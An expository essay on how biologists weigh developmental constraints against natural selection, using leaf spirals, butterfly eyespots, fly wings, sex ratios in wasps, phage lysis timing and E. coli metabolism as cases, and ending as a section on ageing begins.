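Biologists use the word "constraint" differently. In *Genotype networks shed light on evolutionary constraints*, Wagner (2011) counts selection itself among the causes of constraint. In *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, Salazar-Ciudad (2021) argues that neither "constraint" nor "bias" accurately describes what development does in evolution. Development produces every form that selection acts on, whereas both words suggest that it removes forms from a full set that already exists. Whichever term they use, biologists still need to know which variants arise and how often.

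### Leaf spirals

The philosopher Ron Amundson argues in *Two Concepts of Constraint* (1994) that biologists use the word "constraint" in two senses. A *constraint on adaptation* prevents an organism from being as well adapted as it could be. A *constraint on form* prevents it from having certain shapes, whether or not those shapes would have been better.

Optimality modellers generally use "constraint" in the first sense. In their 1986 book on foraging, David Stephens and John Krebs treat constraints as part of the model. If a bird chooses poor food when rich food is available, the modeller looks for a limit that the model left out, and may find that the bird can't see the difference. With that limit included, the choice is optimal. They conclude that without a hypothesis about good design, nobody would have a basis for proposing a constraint. Gould and Lewontin, by contrast, treat constraints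 and selection as competing explanations.

When embryologists speak of constraints, they usually mean constraints on form. In 1982 Pere Alberch imagined plotting organisms on a graph by their shape, with nothing to represent their fitness. The organisms fall into clusters with gaps between them. Suppose someone bred the members of one cluster for many generations, with as little selection and as much mutation as possible. The gaps should fill up if selection had created them, but most should stay empty if development had. Even then, a few new clusters might appear, made up of forms too unfit to survive in the wild. Alberch leaned towards the second outcome, in which most gaps stay empty.

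The arrangement of leaves on a stem is a good test of both positions. Leaves often grow in a spiral up the stem, in patterns that tend to involve neighbouring Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the previous two). In a 3/5 pattern, the spiral goes round the stem three times before the sixth leaf comes directly above the first. Each leaf is 3/5 of a turn from the last, which is 216 degrees, or 144 degrees measured the other way. In a 34/55 pattern, the angle measured that way is 137.45 degrees. Higher numbers bring it closer to about 137.5 degrees, at which no leaf would ever be exactly above another.

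Chauncey Wright, an American mathematician and early supporter of Darwin, therefore proposed that the spirals were an adaptation that kept leaves from shading each other. The biologist D'Arcy Thompson objected that the low-numbered patterns, in which leaves overlap often, are by far the most common. He added that infinitely many other angles would avoid exact overlap just as well.

G. J. Mitchison gave a developmental explanation of Fibonacci spirals in plants in 1977. In his model, the growing tip and the young leaves release a substance that stops new leaves from forming nearby, so each new leaf forms at the first place below the tip where the substance is weak enough. Mitchison showed that this mechanism produces Fibonacci spirals, as do many others that keep leaves apart. Which Fibonacci numbers appear depends on how much the growing zone widens. In a sunflower head with an 89/144 pattern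 at its edge, the zone would have widened thirtyfold.

In 1988 Karl Niklas simulated how much light plants with different leaf spirals would catch. Some spirals caught less, but changing the tilt of the leaves or the distance between them could make up the loss. These traits respond to selection more readily than the spiral does. Niklas concluded that the spiral was not strictly a developmental constraint. Amundson replies that it is still a constraint on form, because only certain patterns occur.

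The modellers' approach works well for tilt and spacing, because they can take the spiral as given and calculate which tilt catches the most light, but it works badly for the spiral itself. If a plant makes up the lost light, there is no shortfall to explain, so Stephens and Krebs's method would never reveal the constraint. Mitchison explained the spiral by studying growth, without any hypothesis about good design. His explanation competes with Wright's and is better, though selection presumably explains why plants space their leaves out at all. Biologists can therefore treat the constraint as background when they explain the leaves' tilt, even though it competes with selection as an explanation of the spiral.

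A constraint on form reduces fitness only if the missing form would have been fitter, and that is often hard to find out. Four-limbed vertebrates have a single bone in the upper part of each limb, and Amundson thinks we are unlikely to learn whether two would work better. Even the giraffe's nerve, which is plainly longer than it needs to be, may make little difference to how many calves a giraffe has.

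### Butterfly eyespots

One direct way to look for a constraint is to try to breed the missing form. The African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has a row of eyespots along the edge of each wing, each with a white centre, a black ring and a gold ring. In 2002, Patrícia Beldade and colleagues reported that they had bred butterflies with a large eyespot next to a small one. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) compared those results with an attempt to make one eyespot blacker and another more golden.

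Before selection, the correlation between eyespots was similar for both traits, at 0.52 for size and 0.42 for colour. For ten generations, the researchers measured up to about 200 females in each line and bred from the 35 to 40 most extreme. They selected two eyespots in the same direction in some lines and in opposite directions in others. The table gives the range of responses, measured as the change in an eyespot per unit of selection.

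| | Same direction | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.29 to 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.04 |

Selection in opposite directions soon produced combinations of large and small eyespots that did not exist in the original population, but no new combinations of colour. The difference probably isn't due to selecting for size on the forewing and for colour on the hindwing, because the hindwing eyespots in the size lines had also diverged in size.

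Eyespot development offers an explanation. Cells at the centre of each eyespot release a signal that spreads outwards and weakens with distance. A stronger signal makes a larger eyespot, and its strength can vary separately at each centre. The surrounding tissue turns black where the signal exceeds one threshold and gold where it exceeds only a lower one, and these thresholds seem to be the same over much of the wing. To test this, Allen and colleagues pierced young wings at a spot where no eyespot normally grows, which causes one to form. In the lines bred for black eyespots, these extra eyespots had a different balance of black and gold from those in the lines bred for gold, although nobody had selected on that part of the wing.

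Allen and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out every other cause. By chance, the population may have contained rare gene variants that let the sizes change independently of each other, but none that did the same for the colours. An experiment that selects on existing variation for ten generations also can't show what new mutations would eventually make possible.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Roger Sansom proposed in 2003 measuring a constraint's influence by comparing lineages that have it with lineages that don't. Brattström, Aduse-Poku and colleagues made such a comparison in *A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots* (2020), using 1,249 males from 288 kinds of butterfly in the group that includes *Bicyclus*. In most genera, the two main forewing eyespots varied independently in size but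 closely matched in colour. But in *Heteropsis*, a genus from Madagascar, most species had a much wider yellow ring on the rear eyespot than on the front one.

The researchers then moved the centre of the rear eyespot to other parts of the wing in 473 *Heteropsis* pupae. Near the front of the wing, the moved centre produced a narrow yellow ring, but the ring became much wider where the centre's signal crossed a particular vein. The signal was the same, so the tissue behind the vein must have been responding differently. *Heteropsis* had apparently gained separate thresholds for responding to the signal in different parts of the wing, and its eyespots then diversified rapidly.

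This is strong evidence that shared thresholds had kept the colours from evolving independently. It is weaker evidence about how much the constraint alone mattered, because selection may have changed too. *Heteropsis* butterflies flash their eyespots to startle predators, while other genera mainly use theirs to draw attacks away from the body.

### Fly wings over millions of years

In 2017 David Houle and colleagues asked whether biases in variation also affect evolution over much longer periods. They found that the aspects of wing shape that mutations alter most in fruit flies also vary most within a species and have diverged most between species over 40 million years. *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* extends the comparison to a sepsid fly, whose ancestors split from those of fruit flies about 64 million years ago. The variation that development tends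 to produce in its wings accounted for 76 per cent of the differences in how strongly mutation affects aspects of fruit-fly wings, and 38 per cent of the differences in how far those aspects have diverged. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* reports a similar correlation across 43 fly families and 185 million years.

A shortage of variants can't fully explain why fly wings have evolved so slowly, because the wings vary in every aspect of shape that researchers have measured. *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (Cai 2026) cites an estimate that they have diverged at about one ten-thousandth of the rate expected from drift alone.

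Cai simulated populations of 500 flies in which selection acted only on wing size. Because each mutation affected both size and shape, selection on size also reduced the variation in shape. Shape diverged about a hundred times more slowly than under drift, and the aspects of shape that mutation altered most still diverged most. Data from real flies give this account some support, since wing size has less genetic variation, relative to what mutation supplies, than any of the 24 shape traits. Cai acknowledges that a hundredfold slowdown falls short of the estimate, but notes that stronger selection would produce a larger slowdown.

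Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, measured selection directly. They put each fly in a vial with a mate and a rival, counted the offspring and measured the fly's wing. They obtained full records for 1,806 flies. Flies with unusual wing shapes did worse, a pattern called stabilizing selection, and nearly all of this effect came from the males. The researchers doubt that wing shape itself was the cause, since flying well hardly matters in a vial, and 29 flies with missing cross-veins did no worse than the rest. More likely, the gene variants that alter wing shape also harm something else that affects reproduction. The result held when the researchers allowed for wing size, which suggests that size is not the only trait involved.

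They then calculated whether selection this strong could account for the similarity of wings across species. In their model, drift adds $G/N_e$ to the variance between lineages in each generation. Here *G* is the genetic variance within a species, and $N_e$ is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. Selection pulls every lineage back towards the same best shape at a rate α, which removes a share 2α of the variance between them. The two effects balance when that variance is

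$$V = \frac{G}{2\alpha N_e}$$

With their estimate of α, 0.00017, the model matches the observed differences between species if $N_e$ is about 140. Without stabilizing selection, $N_e$ would have to be nearly 20 million. Some estimates of $N_e$ for fruit flies are in the hundreds, but others exceed a million, and at a million the model predicts only about one seven-thousandth of the observed variance. Brändén and De Lisle also think it untenable that all flies share a single best wing shape, so they offer the calculation as a proof of concept.

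Selection acted most strongly against the aspects of wing shape that vary most, so it doesn't explain why they vary more than others. The researchers think development is the likelier cause. On present evidence, selection explains much of why fly wings have changed so little, and biases in variation help explain the direction of the changes that did occur.

### Constraints added after a failure

If the only evidence that Stephens and Krebs's bird has poor eyesight is that it chose the poor food, the constraint is no better supported than the travel cost Cowie added for his great tits. The same is true when a critic claims that development prevents a trait and the only evidence is that the trait is absent.

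The remedy is to find evidence for the constraint other than the failed prediction itself. Someone could test whether the bird can learn to tell the two foods apart when doing so earns a large reward. Similarly, studies of female anatomy in the dung flies led researchers to correct the model of how sperm reaches storage.

A claim of constraint should also predict something beyond the failure that prompted it. If thresholds shared across the wing tie eyespot colours together, related species should have eyespots that match in colour but not necessarily in size, and any species with mismatched colours should have tissue that responds differently in different places. Brattström and colleagues found both. The absence of a variant from everything observed so far is weak evidence of a constraint, because the variant may not have arisen yet and a larger population or a longer wait could produce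 it. Amundson complains that evolutionary biologists often treat variants that can't develop and variants that haven't yet arisen as equivalent, because they don't examine how development works.

### How closely one looks

In *Adaptationism and the adaptive landscape*, Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith (2009) argue that part of the dispute is about scale. Using malaria as an example, they distinguish three "grains" of analysis, which differ in the length of time and the range of possible forms a biologist considers.

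Over a few generations, genetic details are prominent. For example, the children of people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant don't reliably inherit the same combination. Another variant of the gene protects people who have two copies without making them ill. According to Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith, it hasn't spread because it does badly when paired with either of the common variants, and while it is rare, nearly all its copies are in such pairs. Over a longer period, mutation may supply a variant without this drawback, and selection looks much more powerful. On a still broader view, the question is why humans don't have a fundamentally different immune system that would make malaria harmless, and the answer lies largely in a structure that is hundreds of millions of years old.

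Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith explain the pattern by noting that, on a broader view, selection has more time and more mutations to work with, but also more conceivable forms to explore. At first the extra time matters more, but eventually there are far more possible forms than any population could have tried. They argue that if selection has a special role, it is at the middle scale.

Godfrey-Smith's earlier warning about which traits biologists choose to study applies at this scale too. Researchers usually look at forms similar to an existing species, and that species will often be close to a local optimum. Correctly predicting how long a bird stays in a food patch therefore provides little evidence about whether selection could have given the bird a different kind of brain.

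The eyespots only partly fit this account. Ten generations of selection couldn't separate the colours in *B. anynana*, but evolution separated them in *Heteropsis* over a much longer period. The other genera in the group have had just as long to evolve since their common ancestor, and in most of them the colours still match. Either the necessary change in development is rare, or selection seldom favoured mismatched colours in those butterflies.

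## What evidence shows that a trait is optimal?

Great tits stay longer in a food patch when the next patch is further away, as the marginal value theorem predicts. This is good evidence that selection has shaped how they feed. It is much weaker evidence that they stay for the optimal time, and in most experiments of this kind the animals stay for longer or shorter than that. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober thought that their colleagues often confused these two conclusions, and worked out what a biologist would have to show to establish that a trait is optimal.

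### Three claims about selection

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, distinguish three claims about how a trait evolved:

1. Selection played some role.
2. Selection was an important cause.
3. Selection alone is enough to explain the trait, and the trait is a local optimum.

The claims get stronger down the list. Selection can play some role without being important. Suppose a gene variant lowers fitness by one part in 100,000 in a population of 1,000. Geneticists compare selection with drift using 2*Ns*, where *N* is the effective population size and *s* is the fitness difference, which gives 0.02 here. When 2*Ns* is far below 1, drift overwhelms selection, and ignoring selection doesn't make predictions of the population's future less accurate.

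Selection can also be an important influence on a trait without making it optimal. It keeps the sickle-cell variant common where there is malaria, but most people there still lack the fittest combination of genes, one sickle-cell copy and one normal copy, because parents with that combination can also have children with two copies of the same version.

To find out whether selection is enough to explain a trait, a biologist builds a model that leaves out drift, mutation, migration and the details of inheritance. Orzack and Sober call this a censored model, and optimality models are an example. Selection is a sufficient explanation if adding the missing factors would not make the predictions significantly more accurate. The improvement has to be significant because, as Sober (1996) points out in *Evolution and Optimality*, the fuller model always fits the data at least as well. It contains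 the simpler model as a special case and has more quantities to adjust, so a slightly better fit is no evidence that drift or genetic detail mattered.

Censored models still assume some limits. A model of how many sons a wasp should have may assume that all the wasps lay the same number of eggs. Likewise, no one denies that elephants are locally optimal just because they would escape predators better if they could fly.

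Orzack and Sober define adaptationism as the claim that most traits above the molecular level meet the third standard. This is a demanding version of what Godfrey-Smith later called empirical adaptationism.

### Sons and daughters

The ratio of sons to daughters is a good test of these ideas because the theory gives exact predictions for it. R. A. Fisher explained in 1930 why many species have about as many males as females. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so if males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female. Parents who produce extra sons then have more grandchildren, and sons become more common until the advantage disappears. In general, the theory predicts that parents will invest equally in the two sexes.

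Fisher assumed that males compete for mates across the whole population. In 1967, W. D. Hamilton worked out what happens when they don't. In many parasitic wasps, a few females lay their eggs in the same place, the offspring mate there, and only the daughters fly off to breed elsewhere. A mother's sons then compete partly with each other, so she gains less from having many of them.

Suppose that *n* mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one place. One mother makes a share *s* of her offspring sons, and the others make a share *s\** of theirs sons. Her fitness is proportional to

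$$W(s) = (1-s) + \frac{s}{s+(n-1)s^*}\,\bigl[(1-s)+(n-1)(1-s^*)\bigr]$$

The first term stands for her daughters. The fraction is her sons' share of all the males, and the bracket is the supply of females for them to mate with. At an ESS, she can't do better by departing from what the others do. Setting the derivative to zero at *s* = *s\** gives

$$s^* = \frac{n-1}{2n}$$

With two mothers, a quarter of the offspring should be sons, and with five, two-fifths. In a brood of twenty eggs, that means five sons or eight. As *n* grows, the share approaches Fisher's half. With one mother, the formula gives no sons at all, because extra sons would only compete to fertilise their own sisters. In practice she needs at least one to fertilise them. (Wasps also have an unusual form of inheritance, which makes the exact predictions for them slightly lower.)

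### Why a trend is not enough

Mothers of a hypothetical wasp species produce 10 per cent sons when they lay eggs alone, 15 per cent in pairs and 20 per cent in groups of five. Daughters outnumber sons, and the share of sons rises with the number of mothers, as Hamilton predicted. This would be hard to explain unless selection had influenced how many sons the wasps have. But every percentage differs from the one Hamilton's model predicts, and in groups of five the wasps produce only half the predicted share of sons. Something may have stopped selection well short of the optimum, or the model may have left something out. This evidence would show that selection was important, but not that the wasps' behaviour is optimal.

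The numbers an optimality model predicts have to match the observed ones, and Orzack and Sober want biologists to decide beforehand how close the match must be. Without a standard set in advance, people can judge the same fit differently, as they show with sex-ratio data that John Werren published in 1980. One pair of authors wrote that the data met the predictions "with incredible precision". Robert Trivers invited readers to notice the close fit, beside a graph that omitted some of the points furthest from the prediction. Egbert Leigh saw "a great deal of scatter" in the same data.

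A reasonable standard would require the prediction to fall within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the observed average, roughly the range of values that the data leave plausible. But no single test suits every case. The usual chi-squared test squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divides by the expected number. For a lone wasp the expected number of sons is zero, so a single son makes the misfit infinite. Someone who used this test would then reject Hamilton's model, however well it predicted the wasps' behaviour in groups. Orzack and Sober have no general solution, and ask only that researchers state which test they used so that others can apply the same one.

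### Why individuals matter

In the hawk–dove game, the stable outcome is a population that fights in one contest out of five. Each animal might fight a fifth of the time, or a fifth of the animals might always fight while the rest never do. A biologist who measured only the overall amount of fighting would find that both populations match the model perfectly.

In a population where some animals always play hawk and the rest always play dove, selection explains why a fifth of the animals are hawks, but not why a particular animal is a hawk rather than a dove. Orzack and Sober therefore count the behaviour as optimal only in the population where each animal plays hawk a fifth of the time. They add that in a finite population, where the proportions keep shifting slightly away from equilibrium, selection should favour animals that each play the right mixture.

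This is why they also require repeated measurements of the same individuals, or of closely related ones. If some animals consistently fit the prediction better than others, something besides the selection in the model must account for the difference. But a model may itself predict that individuals should differ. For example, small male dung flies should copulate for longer than large ones, so the test is whether each male does what is best for a male of his size.

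| Result of the test | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The numbers match, and individuals fit equally well | Selection is enough, and the trait is locally optimal |
| The numbers match for the population, but individuals differ or nobody compared them | Selection was important |
| Only the trend matches | Selection was important |
| Neither the numbers nor the trend match | Selection may have played some role |

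Even accurate averages across individuals thus support at most the second claim. This strict standard is reasonable because modellers chose these traits for their importance to survival and reproduction. It would be odd to claim both that selection has perfected such a trait and that large differences in it between individuals are just noise.

### Wasps that passed and wasps that failed

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of tests of optimality models and found only two sets of studies that met both requirements.

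Jane Brockmann, Alan Grafen and Richard Dawkins studied the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus* in the 1970s. A female can dig her own nest or enter one that another female has dug. Either way, she stocks it with katydids, which are relatives of crickets, and will probably lay an egg there unless another wasp comes in and drives her out. She chooses between digging and entering about twelve times in her six weeks of adult life. Entering saves the work of digging, but it is presumably less beneficial when more wasps do it, so the researchers used an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) model to predict the best mixture of the two.

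The model's predictions fit the behaviour of the wasps in New Hampshire. The chi-squared value for the difference was 0.608, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 44 per cent of the time. The researchers also compared the lifetime records of individual wasps and found no significant differences in how often they dug or entered burrows. Orzack and Sober concluded that it was reasonable to call the wasps' nesting behaviour optimal. But the researchers who tested the model could not reconcile it with the behaviour of a population in Michigan.

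Even the New Hampshire result is less secure than it looks. A test that finds no difference between individuals is convincing only if it could have detected one. If every wasp had the same hypothetical 60 per cent chance of digging each time, about one wasp in seven would still dig fewer than five times or more than nine times out of twelve. That much chance variation would make it hard to distinguish wasps with moderately different tendencies. Orzack and Sober acknowledge that studying too few animals biases the test towards finding optimality, and want all studies to use similar numbers of individuals and observations.

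In the other set of studies, Orzack and colleagues examined *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. They founded twelve strains from one wild population, each strain descended from a single female. They measured the proportion of sons that females of each strain produced when laying alone, when laying in a host that another wasp had already used, and when laying alongside various numbers of other females.

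Most of the strains followed the predicted trends, but none matched the predicted sex ratios. For females laying together, the researchers calculated the correlation between each strain's sex ratios and the optimal ones. No strain's confidence interval reached their threshold of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The strains also differed significantly in how well they fitted the predictions. Orzack and Sober concluded that selection had pushed the wasps' sex ratios in the predicted direction but had not made them optimal. They thought genetics had probably kept the ratios from becoming optimal, though this had not been proven.

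The standard of 0.95, which *Nasonia* failed to meet, is somewhat arbitrary but not harsh. The researchers used a rank correlation, which depends only on whether the sex ratios come in the right order. The imaginary wasps with 10, 15 and 20 per cent sons would score a perfect 1, even though all three numbers are wrong.

Fig wasps have given similar results. Millstein, in *Adaptationism and Optimality*, a review of a book edited by Orzack and Sober, describes a chapter in which Edward Herre, Carlos Machado and Stuart West report that fig wasps' sex ratios match the predicted trends but seldom the predicted numbers. They argue that biologists need to test the model's assumptions before drawing any conclusion from a match or a mismatch. For example, if males from different broods could mix more than the model assumes, the best share of sons would be higher.

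Orzack and Sober suggested that the human sex ratio might be optimal too. It is about even when people begin to reproduce, as Fisher's model predicts, and comparisons of families have found no inherited tendency to have sons or daughters. A rival explanation is that men make equal numbers of sperm carrying an X and a Y chromosome. Orzack and Sober reply that more boys than girls are born, which equal numbers of sperm would not by themselves explain.

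This case is weaker than either set of wasp studies. If families don't vary because no variant that changes the ratio has been available, selection can't have acted on the ratio. We would expect every individual to fit the prediction if selection had optimized the ratio, but also if a constraint happened to produce the same ratio.

### The survey that nobody carried out

A single trait can't show whether adaptationism is true in general, so Orzack and Sober proposed collecting forty or fifty studies that met their requirements. If 45 out of 50 traits were locally optimal, they wrote, biologists could accept adaptationism. They suggested organising the work as an "Adaptationism Project", which would cost far less than the Human Genome Project and might take only about ten years. They suspected that many researchers already had suitable measurements of individuals that they had never analysed.

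Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, found that nobody had carried out the survey after 28 years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of the proposal listed only the papers on digger wasps and *Nasonia* as meeting the requirements. Nobody has therefore used this method to test whether most traits are optimal.

The survey would also need independent cases. If twenty related species of wasp all produce mostly daughters, each may have evolved the habit independently, or all may have inherited it from one ancestor. If they inherited it, the habit may have evolved only once, and counting twenty successes would exaggerate the evidence. To avoid this, biologists use family trees to work out how many times a trait changed and whether it changed when the conditions did. Mayr's fleas are good evidence because distantly related species acquired similar bristles on similar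 hosts.

In a chapter that Millstein describes, Orzack and Sober argue that researchers should test for selection while holding ancestry constant, and test for ancestry while holding selection constant, so that neither explanation is accepted by default. Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman disagree with much of this approach, and argue in the same book that family trees alone are neither necessary nor sufficient for explaining why a trait exists. They have a point, because a species may inherit a trait and then keep it only because selection removes every alternative. But researchers have to show this for each species, and they can't do so just by showing that its relatives share the trait.

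### Can anyone test the general claim?

Some critics thought the survey had deeper problems than a shortage of studies. Brandon and Rausher (1996), in *Testing adaptationism*, objected that Orzack and Sober had not said how far back in time their models should reach. Zhang explains the problem with three variants of a trait. In a population of wolves, for example, some might have very long legs, which are best, some long legs, which are second best, and the rest short legs. Chance eliminates the very long legs while they are still rare, and selection then spreads the long legs to every wolf. A biologist whose model starts after the loss can explain the outcome by selection alone, but one whose model starts earlier also needs drift to explain why the best legs are missing.

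Brandon and Rausher proposed starting from the time when all the relevant variants existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they also thought that local optimality was separate from the importance of selection, and that biologists should not use optimality models to test how important selection is.

Zhang accepts the proposed starting point for a single trait but argues that it would undermine the survey, because the traits would cover very different lengths of time. In about 2003, one population of *E. coli* in a long-running laboratory experiment evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, so a model of that trait would cover less than two decades. The coelacanth, a deep-sea fish, may have been adapting its vision to dim blue light for 200 million years. In the survey, each would count as one success or one failure. Zhang sees no sensible way to combine them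 into a measure of how important selection has been, and doesn't think weighting each case by its duration would help, since selection may not act at an even rate.

This is a problem for measuring selection's total influence on the history of life. The problem seems less serious if the survey only measures how often the fittest available variant prevailed, because each trait can then have its own starting point.

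Zhang's objection about sampling is harder to answer. A survey of fifty traits shows something about traits in general only if they are a representative sample, and nobody has a list of all traits to sample from. It isn't clear what the list would include, because the eyes of different species might count as one trait or as thousands, and many features of organisms have never struck any biologist as traits. Sampling from the traits that biologists have already studied would not help, because the result would depend on which ones they had picked, as Godfrey-Smith also warned.

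Zhang also doubts that it would be worth knowing whether most traits are optimal. A biologist can sensibly look for adaptations first even if most traits are not optimal, and can explain a particular trait without knowing what is true of most others. He would rather ask how selection and other factors interact. He accepts some generalisations about traits, such as Allen's rule that warm-blooded animals in cold climates tend to have shorter ears, tails and bills. A survey limited to, say, the sex ratios of wasps that breed in small groups would avoid much of the sampling problem, because researchers could at least list the species.

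The philosopher Angela Potochnik thinks that optimality models don't require adaptationism. Her *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) distinguishes a strong use of these models from a weak one. In the strong use, a biologist claims that selection was the only important influence on the trait, so even a small error in the model's prediction counts against the claim. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model correctly describes selection's role, and expects some error because of other influences.

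Potochnik argues from what biologists choose to test that they seldom intend the strong use. They check whether a trait is heritable, which options are available and how each affects fitness, but they rarely put much effort into finding out whether the trait has reached the optimum.

Even the weak use should consider only options that the population could reach. Kangaroos might conceivably do better by running on two legs than by hopping, but the first evolutionary changes towards running would make them worse at getting around. Even if a model correctly showed that running was better, it would be of little interest, because kangaroos are very unlikely to evolve that way.

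Potochnik's distinction is a good defence of the models, and it fits most of the feeding research, where the models predicted the trends correctly but got the numbers wrong. But a biologist who makes only the weak use of a model, to describe selection's role, can't infer from the model alone what trait a species will have.

### Viruses that burst their hosts too late

In the wild, biologists rarely know which variants were available or how long conditions have stayed the same. In the laboratory, they can set the conditions, let a population evolve for hundreds of generations, and compare it with its ancestors.

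Viruses that infect bacteria, called phages, are convenient for testing whether a trait is optimal. After a phage enters a cell, some minutes pass before the first new phages are complete. More then accumulate at a steady rate until the cell bursts and releases them. A later burst releases more phages but delays their infection of new cells.

If new phages begin to appear at time *E* and the cell bursts at time *L*, the number released is proportional to *L* − *E*. In a population growing at a rate *r* per minute, offspring released later are worth less, by a factor of $e^{-rL}$. The best time to burst therefore maximises

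$$(L-E)\,e^{-rL} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L-E = \frac{1}{r}$$

The phage is in much the same position as an animal in a food patch, and it should leave its host cell sooner when the population is growing fast.

Chantranupong and Heineman (2012), in *A common, non-optimal phenotypic endpoint in experimental adaptations of bacteriophage lysis time*, tested this model on two phages. They let one, ΦX174, evolve for 34 hours, or about 120 generations. By the end its population was doubling 23.4 times an hour, which gives an *r* of 0.27 per minute and a predicted best interval of 3.7 minutes. Genetically identical phages burst their cells at different times, and allowing for this raises the prediction to 5.5 minutes. The actual interval was 11.4 minutes, not detectably shorter than at the start.

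The phage had improved in other ways from its starting rate of 20.8 doublings an hour. The researchers estimated that bursting at the right time would have added another 4.3 doublings an hour, more than the phage gained in the whole experiment.

The researchers also tested whether this phage was simply unable to change when it bursts its host. They grew it on bacteria that lacked a protein it normally needs to burst them, and mutants that could burst these cells soon appeared. Their timing evolved quickly, but it settled at 11.2 minutes, almost the same interval as that of the phages on normal bacteria.

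The researchers might also have calculated the optimum wrongly, so they made bacteria scarce, which slowed the phages' growth and moved the predicted optimum to 8.7 minutes. The phages evolved an interval of 10.0 minutes, not significantly different from before, so the gap had narrowed mainly because the prediction had changed. A biologist who had tested only this environment would have found an error of 15 per cent, about the same as for the dung flies, and might well have thought the model was nearly right.

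The other phage, ST-1, evolved in the predicted direction, but its interval fell only from 10.4 minutes to 8.0, and the optimum was 4.7. It also began producing offspring about two minutes earlier, although the model treats that starting time as fixed.

Chantranupong and Heineman think a constraint is the most likely explanation. In ΦX174, the gene that bursts the cell overlaps another gene, which the phage needs to assemble its outer shell, so a mutation that improves the timing may damage the shell. Geneticists knew about the overlap long before this experiment, which makes it a better explanation than one invented afterwards. But the researchers didn't show directly that the overlap keeps the interval long. The phages might also have evolved a shorter interval with more time, though this seems unlikely given how quickly they reached the same interval from a different starting point.

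Experiments with two other phages, λ and T4, fit the model better. Researchers put normal phages together with mutants that burst their hosts at different times, and different environments favoured different mutants, as the model predicted. Results with another phage, T7, were mixed.

*An Optimal Lysis Time Maximizes Bacteriophage Fitness in Quasi-Continuous Culture* (Kannoly, Singh and Dennehy, 2022) compared strains of the phage λ that burst their hosts after 30 to 140 minutes. The researchers repeatedly moved the phages to fresh bacteria to imitate a gut that constantly washes phages out. Strains that took between 60 and 100 minutes produced the most offspring, and the natural strain takes 63. This suggests that the natural strain is about as good as any alternative tested. This test is less demanding than the one ΦX174 failed, because the researchers did not predict the best time in advance,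 and any time in a 40-minute range would have passed.

Bull and Wang (2010), in *Optimality models in the age of experimental evolution and genomics*, reviewed experiments of this kind and found that some models had failed because the modellers were wrong about the genetics. In other cases the trait evolved as predicted, but through mutations that contradicted expectations from decades of genetic research. A modeller can therefore predict the right trait without understanding which mutations will produce it. Biologists still build such models. Roughgarden (2026), in *Evolutionarily Optimal Phage Life-History Traits*, predicts that making it harder for phages to reach new bacteria will favour phages that burst their hosts later.

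### Bacteria on unfamiliar food

The most striking success is with the bacterium *E. coli*. *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution* (Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson, 2002) used a model of the chemical reactions that the bacterium's genes make possible. The model calculates the fastest growth those reactions allow, given how fast the cells take in food and oxygen. On several common foods, the bacteria were already growing close to this maximum. On glycerol they fell far short of it, probably because their ancestors had never had to live on glycerol alone.

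The researchers then kept the bacteria growing on glycerol for 40 days, or about 700 generations. The cells' doubling time fell from about three hours to 76 minutes, close to the predicted optimum. A second culture took a slightly different route to nearly the same result, and a third, kept at a higher temperature, also reached its optimum. Growth in the first two cultures didn't improve further over another 300 generations.

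This is much stronger evidence than a trend, because the researchers had a numerical prediction before the experiment, did not adjust the model afterwards, and saw separate populations reach the predicted state and stay there. But the model predicts only how efficiently the cells will use the food they take in, not how fast they will take it in. On malate and acetate, the bacteria also came to grow about 20 per cent faster, by taking in more food and oxygen while using them as efficiently as before.

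Harcombe, Delaney and colleagues (2013), in *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism*, count five of the six foods in that research as successes. They wanted a more direct test, and used labelled carbon to trace how food moves through the cell's chemical pathways. They compared the results with the model's predictions for three sets of evolved bacteria:

| Bacteria | Generations | Result |
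|---|---|---|
| Ten populations on glucose | 50,000 | Moved slightly away from the optimum |
| Seven populations on lactate, a poor food | 900 | Moved towards the optimum |
| Three pairs of populations, each pair missing an important gene, on glucose | 600 to 800 | Some moved towards it and some away |

The populations on glucose evolved for by far the longest, and they came to grow 45 per cent faster on average. Yet the way they sent glucose through their pathways allowed slightly less growth per gram than their ancestor's had. The drop averaged only 0.8 per cent, but it occurred in nine populations out of ten.

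Harcombe and colleagues explain this by noting that selection in a flask of fresh food favours the bacteria that multiply fastest, even if they waste some of the food, whereas the model maximises growth per unit of food. When bacteria start out using a food inefficiently, as they did with lactate, changes that speed up their growth tend to make them more efficient too, so the model predicts the direction correctly. When they are already efficient, they can grow faster by taking in more food, at a small loss of efficiency. The model probably succeeded with glycerol partly because the bacteria used it so inefficiently at the start.

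## Why do organisms age if survival aids reproduction?

Senescence, or ageing, is the decline of survival and fertility with age. Other things being equal, an animal that did not age would leave more offspring than one that did, so selection should favour bodies that last. Yet *Variation in actuarial senescence does not reflect life span variation across mammals* (Péron, Lemaître and colleagues, 2019) examined zoo records for 96 mammal species and found that the risk of death rises with age.

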